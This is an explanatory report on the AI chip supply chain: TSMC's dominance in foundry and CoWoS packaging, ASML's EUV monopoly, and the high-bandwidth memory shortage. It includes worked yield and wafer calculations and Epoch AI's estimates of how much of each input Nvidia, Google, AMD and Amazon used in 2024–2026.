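# Google's TPUs, TSMC's manufacturing capacity and the concentration of AI chip supply

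## How an AI chip is made and who makes it

An artificial intelligence (AI) accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix calculations needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia and AMD sell one kind, the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). Google designs another, the tensor processing unit (TPU), for its own data centres and increasingly for other companies. None of the three runs a chip factory, so they rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators used its manufacturing technology, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

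TSMC depends on other firms in turn. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print its finest circuits, and three companies make the memory that sits beside the processor. How much these few firms can produce largely determines how much computing power AI developers can buy.

### Designers and foundries

For much of the industry's history, chip companies designed, manufactured and sold their own products. Intel still does, as do Samsung and the other big memory makers. The industry calls such companies integrated device manufacturers. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to be a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and to sell no chips of its own. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its *Company Profile*.

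Foundries made it possible to sell chips without owning a chip factory, or fab. Nvidia is one such "fabless" company. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, mainly for their own data centres, and some hire companies such as Broadcom or MediaTek to help with the design. Quite a few firms can now design an accelerator, but nearly all of them rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC.

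### Circuit design

In the design stage, engineers turn the specification for a new accelerator into data that defines the patterns for every layer of the chip. According to the OECD, this takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars. Designers release a new generation every one or two years.

The engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing), simulate the circuit and look for errors before the chip is made. They also license ready-made blocks, such as the part that connects a chip to an Ethernet port. Two Californian companies, Cadence and Synopsys, together with Arm in Britain, hold more than 60 percent of the market for the software and 70 percent for the blocks. The software has to match a development kit that each foundry issues for its own process, so moving a design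 from TSMC to Samsung means redoing much of the work.

Each pattern then goes onto a mask, a plate that plays roughly the part of a photographic negative.

### Lithography and wafer fabrication

The fab begins with a blank wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch equipment maker's annual report for 2025, describes how a fab adds one layer of circuitry:

1. Machines deposit a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
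2. They coat the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the photoresist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
5. Reactive gases etch away the excess material and leave the circuit.
6. For some layers, a bombardment with ions tunes the semiconductor's electrical properties.
7. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist.

The cycle then repeats for the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. The wafer leaves the fab carrying many copies of the same die, the piece of silicon that will do the calculating. Some dies will not work, and the share that do is called the yield.

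Step 3 determines how small the circuits can be. Engineers estimate the smallest feature a machine can print with the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers everything else in the process. Other things equal, halving the wavelength halves the feature size. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or longer. A fab can print finer detail with them by exposing the same layer several times through different masks, but this adds steps and chances for error. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use much shorter wavelengths and can print such a layer in one exposure. DUV machines still print most layers, and EUV machines print the most intricate ones.

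Only ASML makes EUV machines. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in lithography, have no working EUV system to sell. ASML's main campus is in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, but about 80 percent of its bill of materials comes from outside suppliers, of which it has about 5,100. The projection optics come from its German partner Carl Zeiss SMT, in which ASML has a 24.9 percent stake. To build more EUV machines, ASML therefore needs more output from its suppliers. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. Both increases together would add 69 percent in two years. In October 2026, ASML still warned that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t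 keep up* (2026).

### How TSMC came to lead

TSMC's fabs could process the equivalent of more than 17 million 300 mm wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month. Most of that capacity is used for older technology and products other than accelerators. TSMC's six largest fabs are all in Taiwan. It also has 300 mm fabs in Nanjing and Arizona, and a majority-owned one in Japan.

TSMC's lead has grown quickly. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, estimates each foundry's share of the industry's revenue every quarter. It gave TSMC 53.1 percent for the third quarter of 2021, according to Jeong's *The 3Q Foundry Market Grew by 12%... TSMC-Samsung Gap Slightly Widened*. The Korean newspaper Asia Economy reported that TSMC's share rose from 57.9 percent in the same quarter of 2023 to 64.9 percent in that of 2024, while Samsung's fell from 12.4 to 9.3 percent. For the third quarter of 2025,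 TrendForce (2025) estimated TSMC's share at 71 percent and Samsung's at 6.8 percent. These shares cover the whole foundry market, including older technology. For the most advanced chips alone, the OECD put TSMC's share at 90 percent, based on 2024 data.

Scale probably explains much of why TSMC's rivals fell behind. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), points out that a leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and that running it at a profitable yield takes know-how that rivals find hard to copy. Only a firm with very large volumes earns that money back. TSMC can spread the cost of each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, over many customers. In the third quarter of 2025, for instance, Apple's orders for new iPhones and Nvidia's for its Blackwell accelerators both lifted TSMC's revenue.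 Making more wafers also gives TSMC more practice at finding defects. Intel, which had long manufactured mainly for itself, struggled to keep pace with the technology and lost share. Samsung's foundry lost ground in 2024 as products on its advanced processes neared the end of their lives and demand for phone and PC chips stagnated.

The gap between TSMC and its rivals depends on more than who reaches a new node first. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's first was still two quarters away. But large orders depend on yield, and Samsung's is still too low. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* describes the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process as the key to winning advanced orders. It puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75 percent in an early count for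 the third quarter of 2026.

### Memory

A fast processor die is of little use if it has to wait for data, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), vertical stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three integrated manufacturers make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. SK Hynix has more than half the market.

The memory makers also start from silicon wafers, and they deliver finished stacks. Their production partly overlaps with that of processors. The newest stacks contain a logic die, which Samsung's foundry division makes for Samsung's own HBM4 memory, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Memory makers now also use EUV lithography, so they order from ASML, as TSMC does.

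### Packaging and testing

The next step, packaging, joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one component. Packaging used to mean cutting up the wafer, putting each die in a protective case and connecting it to a circuit board, but for accelerators it is now a manufacturing process in its own right. TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), joins one or more processor dies and several HBM stacks so closely that data can pass between them at very high speed. The result is a complete accelerator, ready for testing. If the package fails at this point, good memory can be lost with it.

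Specialist contractors do most of the world's ordinary packaging and testing. The largest include ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, and JCET and Tongfu of China. But the work for advanced chips has been moving in-house, as TSMC, Samsung and Intel have built up their own packaging and want to outsource less of it.

### Server assembly

Accelerators then go to server makers, who fit them onto boards and into racks with networking, power and cooling equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues distinguish companies that sell servers under their own names, such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo, from those that build to order for others, such as Quanta, Wiwynn, Inventec and Foxconn. The work takes place in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, including Mexico. This stage is much harder to trace than chipmaking because it involves so many components and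 sites. It ends at the data centre, where the accelerators are the most expensive item.

### How concentrated each step is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, here called the concentration index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC has about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which alone contributes 90² = 8,100. The other 10 percent would add 100 points if one rival held it all, or 10 points if ten rivals split it equally. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which for packaging is 1.2.

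Akimitsu's paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses data as of July 2026, scores the steps of the chain on this scale. The scores are minimums because the paper does not square the shares of small firms that a source groups together. The figures come from the market researchers TrendForce, Counterpoint Research, Yole and Synergy Research Group, from analysts the paper does not name, from Chris Miller's book *Chip War* (2022), and from a 2021 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

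| Step | Leading share | Index | Year | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74%, top three firms | 2,030 | 2025 | TrendForce |
| Silicon wafers | 90%, top five firms | – | 2025 | unnamed analysts |
| Fab equipment, all types | 70%, top five firms | – | 2025 | Yole |
| EUV lithography | 100%, ASML | 10,000 | 2021–22 | CSET; Miller |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92%, Taiwan | – | 2021 | CSET |
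| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, top firm | 4,174 | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 2025 | TrendForce |
| AI accelerators, by seller | 86%, one firm | – | 2025 | unnamed analysts |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63%, top three firms | 1,410 | 2025 | Synergy Research Group |

A dash means that Akimitsu found only the largest share. The memory score of 4,174 is the sum of the squares of the three shares, 57, 22 and 21 percent.

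Some rows are better supported than others. A note in the paper dates all of these figures to 2025 but cites the 2021 CSET report for Taiwan's 92 percent. That figure predates the start of Intel's advanced production in the United States, and it is a country's share, so it is not comparable with a firm's. The EUV row also relies on old sources, but ASML's own report confirms it. A high score does not by itself prove that a firm can dictate prices, because pricing power depends on the firm's customers and on how easily competitors could enter the market.

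### Why every step has to keep pace

An accelerator needs its parts in fixed proportions. If a designer has processor dies for L accelerators, packaging for P and memory for M, the number it can finish is the smallest of the three:

output = min(L, P, M)

The scarcest input limits how many accelerators a designer can ship. In an invented example, a designer has dies for 100,000 accelerators, memory for 90,000 and packaging for 80,000, so it can ship 80,000. Another 10,000 sets of memory would not increase shipments. Packaging for another 20,000 would increase them by only 10,000, because the memory would run out at 90,000. Masks, testing and server parts can limit shipments in the same way.

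Buyers also cannot always obtain a missing part by paying more. Akimitsu distinguishes two ways a scarce input can do damage. The first is by becoming more expensive, which matters in proportion to the input's share of the product's cost. If a material makes up 1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price makes the chip about 1 percent more expensive. The second is by becoming unavailable. Gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China, is a negligible part of a chip's cost, but a manufacturer that needs it and cannot get it cannot make any chips.

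The parts also have to arrive in the right order. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's output of advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM each chip designer uses. It warns in its *AI chip components documentation* that a count of finished chips does not show which of these inputs is holding up production. By Epoch AI's accounting, the logic wafers for some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips were finished at the end of September 2025, but those chips had not yet used any packaging capacity or memory. The wafers had already taken up scarce capacity at TSMC, but none of their dies could go into a server until packaging and memory were available.

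## How many accelerators a wafer yields, and which input runs short

TSMC measures its capacity in wafers. To convert that into finished accelerators, an analyst has to know how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of them work and how many accelerators survive packaging. An analyst can also work backwards from a year's accelerator sales to the wafers, packaging and memory that went into them. Outsiders use this method to work out which input limited production, because the companies do not publish the figures.

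### Dies per wafer and yield

A wafer is round and dies are rectangular, so some silicon at the edge goes to waste. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, estimate the number of whole dies as follows:

N = π(D/2)² / A − πD / √(2A)

D is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, which waste a larger share of the wafer when the dies are large.

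Some of the whole dies will contain a defect. If defects land at random and independently of one another, the share of dies without any is:

Y = e^(−d₀A)

Here d₀ is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is in square centimetres too. *SIAM* (2021), a study of AI chips built from several small dies, uses this version, the Poisson model. Real defects tend to cluster. Several may land on the same die, which leaves more of the others clean. Du and colleagues allow for this with the negative binomial model:

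Y = (1 + d₀A/α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and as α grows the result approaches the Poisson figure. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips with several dies, lists this formula among the most widely used.

A large die is therefore costly because fewer fit on the wafer and each is more likely to have a defect. Lithography also sets a hard limit on die size, since a machine typically exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, uses an 800 mm² chip as its test case because it still fits in one field. A designer who wants much more silicon than that has to join several dies in one package.

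A die's dimensions also affect the cost of a wafer. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares two dies for a memory-based accelerator. Four dies of 15.2 by 12.8 mm fit in one exposure field, but four of 15.4 by 15 mm do not, so a wafer of the larger dies needs more exposures. The study assumes that 10 percent more exposures make a wafer 2.9 percent more expensive.

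### A worked example

This example uses an invented accelerator with two dies of 800 mm² each, made on a process with 0.05 defects per square centimetre. The wafer costs $20,000, the central price for a 3-nanometre wafer in both Yoon and colleagues' cost model and Epoch AI's. The outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which leaves a usable diameter of 294 mm. Packaging succeeds 98 percent of the time, in line with Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026).

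| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | formula above, with D = 294 and A = 800 | about 62 |
| Die yield | e^(−0.05 × 8) | 67% |
| Good dies | 62 × 0.67 | about 41.6 |
| Pairs of good dies | 41.6 ÷ 2 | 20.8 |
| Finished accelerators | 20.8 × 0.98 | 20.4 |
| Silicon cost per accelerator | $20,000 ÷ 20.4 | about $980 |

The fractions are averages over many wafers. Allowing for clustering, with α = 3, changes little and gives a die yield of 69 percent. Both results fall within the 50 to 85 percent range that Epoch AI gives as typical for advanced nodes.

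The defect density matters much more. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) cites 0.09 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and puts the yield of a 510 mm² die at around 60 percent. At that density, the die yield in the example falls to 49 percent, so the wafer yields fewer than 15 accelerators and the silicon in each costs about $1,350. Real losses may be smaller, because designers can often save a flawed die by switching off the damaged part.

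Smaller dies would also help. If the designer splits the same 1,600 mm² of silicon into four dies of 400 mm², about 137 fit on the wafer and 82 percent of them work, enough for 27 or 28 accelerators instead of 20. But the package then has more dies to connect. The links between them take up some of the silicon, and packaging may fail more often.

### From accelerators back to wafers

Epoch AI starts from the number of accelerators and calculates the wafers needed to make them:

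logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Dies per wafer" accounts for the number of dies in each accelerator, so the 62 dies in the example count as 31 pairs. The formula includes packaging yield because the dies in a failed package are lost. A million of these hypothetical accelerators would need 1,000,000 ÷ (31 × 0.67 × 0.98), or about 49,000 wafers.

Packaging has its own wafers and its own formula:

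CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer, a thin layer of wiring under the processor dies and the memory. Epoch AI adds up the areas of the dies and the HBM stacks, at 11 by 11 mm per stack, and calculates how many interposers of that size fit on a wafer. If the invented accelerator has eight stacks, its interposer must cover at least 2 × 800 + 8 × 121 = 2,568 mm². The dies-per-wafer formula, which is rough for such large pieces, gives between 13 and 14 packages per wafer. A million accelerators would take about 75,000 CoWoS wafers, 1.5 times the number of logic wafers they need.

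For memory, Epoch AI counts dollars, because the available figures for the whole market are in dollars:

HBM spending = units × gigabytes per unit × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The HBM for a million accelerators would cost $2.9 billion if each had 192 gigabytes, as Nvidia's B200 does, at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

In this example, the processor silicon is the cheapest of the three inputs, at about $980 per accelerator. The memory costs about $2,940. Packaging costs about $1,280 at Epoch AI's price of $17,000 per wafer for CoWoS-L, the version used for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. At Yoon and colleagues' CoWoS-L price of $0.39 per square millimetre, it would cost about $1,000.

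### How Epoch AI estimated supply and use

Epoch AI applied these formulas to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest US designers of accelerators, for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. It needed to know the world's supply of each input as well as the amount each designer used.

To estimate the number of logic wafers, Epoch AI started with the revenue that TSMC reports for its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre families. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at an assumed price of $20,000 each. Epoch AI then assumed that TSMC had 90 percent of the world's capacity at these nodes, which gave a world total of about 445,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis put TSMC's shipments that quarter at 385,000. Epoch AI's counts for TSMC are between 4 and 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, perhaps because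 the true average price was above $20,000.

TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took analysts' estimates for the end of each year and drew straight lines between them. The estimates rise from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. For memory, Epoch AI estimated total HBM revenue by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. It then checked the quarterly results against annual totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

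At the supply rates of late 2025, a million of the hypothetical accelerators would use about 14 percent of a month's leading-edge wafers, nearly 80 percent of a month's HBM, and all of a month's packaging capacity or slightly more.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI started from its own estimates of how many accelerators each company sold and made two main corrections, the first for timing. Manufacturers use the wafers and memory for an accelerator weeks before it is sold. Epoch AI assumes a lag of ten weeks for logic and eight for packaging and HBM, so it assigns about 77 percent of the logic, and two-thirds of the packaging and memory, to the quarter before the sale.

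The second correction is for chips that a company had made or partly made but not sold. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of it to data-centre GPUs and divides that amount by an estimated production cost per chip to get the number of units. It assumes that about 70 percent of the unfinished chips had already reached packaging, and so had used memory and CoWoS capacity as well as logic. It also adds back accelerators that export controls left unsold.

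This method does not work for Google, because its outside manufacturing partners hold the unfinished TPUs. Epoch AI instead estimated the inputs TPUs used in late 2025 from the number it expected to ship in early 2026. Broadcom, which helps design the TPU, had forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter. Epoch AI subtracted 40 percent for networking chips and assumed that TPUs made up 85 percent of the rest, which leaves $5.46 billion. Its model converted that revenue into about 441,000 TPUs for the first calendar quarter, with a 90 percent range of 261,000 to 628,000.

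Nearly every figure in the model has such a range. Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges and reports the median and the middle 90 percent of the results.

### What the four designers used

In 2025, the four companies used about 10 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90 percent of HBM by value. In 2024, they used about 7 percent of the logic wafers and 66 percent of the HBM.

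| Designer | CoWoS | HBM | HBM, TrendForce's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 58.5% | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 8.6% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% | 8% |

Amazon's packaging share in the table is 87 percent minus the shares of Nvidia, Google and AMD. Nvidia used 7.4 percent of leading-edge logic, so Google, AMD and Amazon together used less than 3 percent.

Nvidia took about 377,000 CoWoS packaging wafers in 2025. Google took about 81,000, up from 51,000 in 2024. Nvidia used roughly $64,000 of memory per wafer and Google about $35,000. Part of this gap arises because Epoch AI counts memory that Nvidia bought ahead but has no such figure for Google. Still, the gap suggests that a memory shortage affects Nvidia more, relative to its size, than a packaging shortage does.

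The four companies' spending on components more than doubled:

| Year | Logic | CoWoS | HBM | Other parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.1bn | $4.0bn | $12.1bn | $2.8bn | $22.0bn |
| 2025 | $7.0bn | $8.3bn | $31.5bn | $5.3bn | $52.1bn |

These costs cover making the accelerators and exclude servers, networking, cooling and buildings. Memory accounted for two-thirds of the increase. In its quarterly breakdown, Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 percent of component cost in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13 or 14 percent. If errors in every price all pushed memory's share the same way, it could be as low as 54 percent or as high as 73 percent in late 2025, but memory would still be the largest cost.

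Accelerator designers can afford to bid high for wafers in a shortage because logic is a small share of an accelerator's cost. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise the price of 3-nanometre wafers by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026. Logic makes up 13 percent of component cost, so a 15 percent increase would raise the total cost of an accelerator's components by only about 2 percent.

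### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI's annual totals agree fairly well with those of other analysts. The largest disagreement about Google is with the bank JP Morgan, which counted 96,000 CoWoS wafers for Broadcom in 2025, while Epoch AI counted 81,000 for the TPU. Broadcom also works on accelerators for other companies, such as Meta, and JP Morgan's figure may include those chips. Epoch AI's estimates of Google's and AMD's packaging shares match those of the trade site SemiWiki, but SemiWiki is also one of Epoch AI's sources for total CoWoS capacity, so this match is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent source.

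The model's main weakness is its number of accelerators. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's deployed Trainium2 accelerators from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching to figures Amazon had disclosed. The random draws cannot reveal such an error, because they only vary the model's inputs within the ranges its builders thought plausible. Yields, die sizes and the number of packages per wafer are also estimates.

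Changes of method have moved the results by a few percentage points but have not altered the contrast between logic and the other inputs, CoWoS and HBM. An earlier Epoch AI calculation, which assumed a 16-week lag for logic, gave 2025 shares of about 12 percent for logic and more than 90 percent for both CoWoS and HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gave about 11 percent for logic, and the current figure is 10 percent.

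The 13 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 not accounted for by the four designers' estimated use could have gone to other designers, such as Meta or Microsoft, or stood idle, or it could be an error in the model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the chance that the four companies' estimated use exceeded total supply in 2025, which would be impossible, at about 0 percent for packaging and 5 percent for HBM. Estimates for single quarters are much less certain, because they depend on the assumed lags and on when Nvidia built up its inventory.

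### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Judging by the quarterly figures, the shortage seems to have moved from CoWoS packaging to another input. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 during 2025. The designers' share dropped to 83 percent in the second quarter and stayed between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of the year.

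By contrast, the four companies' share of the world's HBM rose. They used between 64 and 68 percent of it throughout 2024, about 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the fourth.

A high share does not by itself prove a shortage. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, so AI designers would use most of the supply even if there were plenty. Part of the rise in the four US designers' share of HBM came from other buyers leaving the market. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in late 2024, before US export controls took effect. More than a third of that quarter's supply went to buyers other than the four designers, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December alone. Once the controls cut off Chinese buyers, the four designers' share would have risen even if their orders had not grown.

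The behavior of suppliers and customers is better evidence of a shortage. TSMC's chief executive said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025 by the second half of the year. Major customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and EUV machines at SK Hynix. They would hardly have done so if packaging had still been their main constraint.

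The packaging shortage affected chip designers differently. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, while TPUs, Trainium and AMD's accelerators used an older version, CoWoS-S. CoWoS-L at first had lower yields, until a mask change solved the problem in late 2024. By mid-2025, according to industry reports cited by Epoch AI, stocks of CoWoS-S were building up while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. Google may therefore have had enough packaging when Nvidia did not, a difference that worldwide averages don't show.

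### Why HBM takes so much wafer capacity

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, and memory makers can use much of the same wafer capacity for HBM and ordinary DRAM. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much of that capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026.

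Stacking is one likely reason. Yoon and colleagues note that taller stacks are harder to make and put yield at risk. If, for illustration, each layer goes on successfully 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, compared with 89 percent of twelve-layer ones. A failed stack can waste the good dies in it. Several accelerators, including Amazon's Trainium3 and a version of Google's TPU v8, are moving from eight-layer stacks to twelve-layer ones.

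The three-to-one ratio limits how much HBM the industry can gain by making less of other kinds of memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80 percent of 2026's HBM demand. But the wafers used for that memory would yield only a third as many bits of HBM, or about 27 percent of demand. A 10 percent fall, close to what the analysts expect, would provide about 11 percent of demand.

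The same figures imply that HBM makes up around 9 percent of DRAM demand in bits but uses more than a fifth of DRAM wafer capacity. This helps explain why a fairly low-volume product can create a shortage across the whole memory market.

Demand for HBM has also risen because each accelerator carries more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. A designer that moved from the H100 to the B300 and sold the same number of chips would need 3.6 times as much HBM. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole HBM market roughly doubled.

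Memory makers now have less reason to shift wafers to HBM, because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its margins are close to or above those on existing HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect that accelerator designers will have to pay more for additional supply, probably from the next round of contracts in 2027. Epoch AI also expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

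### Two estimates of AI's share of logic

Epoch AI's figure of 10 percent and the forecast by Chiam and colleagues can both be right, because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure makes AI look like a minor customer for leading-edge logic. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI will take just under 60 percent of the output of TSMC's N3 family, its 3-nanometre processes, in 2026.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
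|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025, looking back | 2026, a forecast from March |
| Total supply | 3 and 5 nanometres, worldwide | N3 at TSMC |
| AI chips counted | accelerators from four designers | accelerators, host processors and networking chips |
| AI's share | about 10% | just under 60% |

In 2025, all of Nvidia's main accelerators used processes in TSMC's 5-nanometre family, and Apple probably used more N3 wafers than the four AI designers combined. In 2026, Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators and Amazon's Trainium3 joined the latest TPUs on N3, which put far more AI demand on a smaller pool of wafers.

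AI's 60 percent share of N3 wafers in 2026 can be roughly converted to a share of all leading-edge wafers, for comparison with its 10 percent in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025, so 10 percent is some 380,000. For 2026, TechNode reported N3 capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. That is about 2 million a year, of which AI's 60 percent is 1.2 million. If output of 5-nanometre-class wafers stays at the 2.4 million that Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the total is about 4.4 million, and AI's N3 wafers make up just over a quarter of it. Blackwell still uses the 5-nanometre family and should outsell Rubin in 2026. If Nvidia used as many of those wafers as in 2025, AI's share would reach about a third.

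AI's share of leading-edge logic probably rose steeply between 2025 and 2026, but to about a third, not 60 percent. Part of that increase comes from counting host processors and networking chips, which Epoch AI left out. The calculation also excludes TSMC's newest 2-nanometre wafers and assumes that 5-nanometre capacity did not change.

The 10 percent figure is good evidence that accelerator designers had room to grow in 2025 by outbidding phone and PC makers. It does not mean that fabs had spare wafers, since customers of all kinds were using the capacity heavily, so it is a poor guide to 2026, when designers needed N3 in particular. The 60 percent figure is a better measure of that shortage, but it depends on a forecast of customers' orders. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of N3 to reach 86 percent in 2027.

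Neither percentage translates directly into a number of accelerators. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000, could instead make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. That is 6 to 7 Rubins per wafer, or about 14 TPUs, compared with 20 in the worked example. Lower yields on real N3 dies could explain part of the gap. The estimate may also include other N3 chips used alongside the accelerators, such as Nvidia's host processors and switches.

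By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered N3 wafers the main bottleneck for accelerators and thought pressure on CoWoS packaging was easing. They argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply could fill. If TSMC plans this way, wafers and packaging will tend to run short at about the same time, making it harder to name a single scarce input.

Later reports fit that picture better than a clear easing. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was answering a question about a rival packaging technology from Intel, so the remark is weaker evidence than a capacity figure. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both advanced wafers and packaging. Tom's Hardware's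 *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* added that packaging equipment was taking up to eight months to arrive.

In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom was short of wafers and packaging and had also named optical components and printed circuit boards as supply limits. Epoch AI's model does not track the supply of the last two.

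## Why TSMC's capacity is short and how it is divided among chip designers

In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all needed wafers from TSMC's N3 family. Until then, chips for phones and PCs had filled most of that capacity. TSMC's next N3 fab will not start volume production until 2027, so some customers are getting fewer wafers than they want. TSMC explains on earnings calls how it plans capacity but does not publish how much each customer gets, so those figures come mostly from analysts and the trade press.

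### How accelerators moved to N3

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023. According to Chiam and colleagues, the first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. A later version, N3E, was cheaper because it needed far fewer EUV layers, and more designers adopted it. Apple used N3 for iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek used it for phone chips, and Intel used it for PC processors.

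The main accelerator designers then moved to N3 at nearly the same time:

| Designer | Accelerators on N3 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v7, then v8 | v7 in production in 2025, move to v8 begins in 2026 |
| AMD | MI350X, parts of MI400 | MI350X already on N3 by early 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | first wafers in early 2026, most output in the second half |
| Nvidia | Rubin | output rises during 2026 |
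| Meta | MTIA | much smaller volumes |

Other chips in AI data centres have also moved to N3, including Nvidia's Vera host processor, new network switches and the signal processors in optical links. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, C.C. Wei said that AI agents were also reviving demand for central processors (CPUs). Nearly all CPU designers are TSMC customers, so they compete with accelerator designers for the same advanced wafers.

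Nvidia is still selling Blackwell alongside Rubin, so it needs wafers from both the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre families. This probably limits how much 5-nanometre equipment TSMC can switch to 3-nanometre production.

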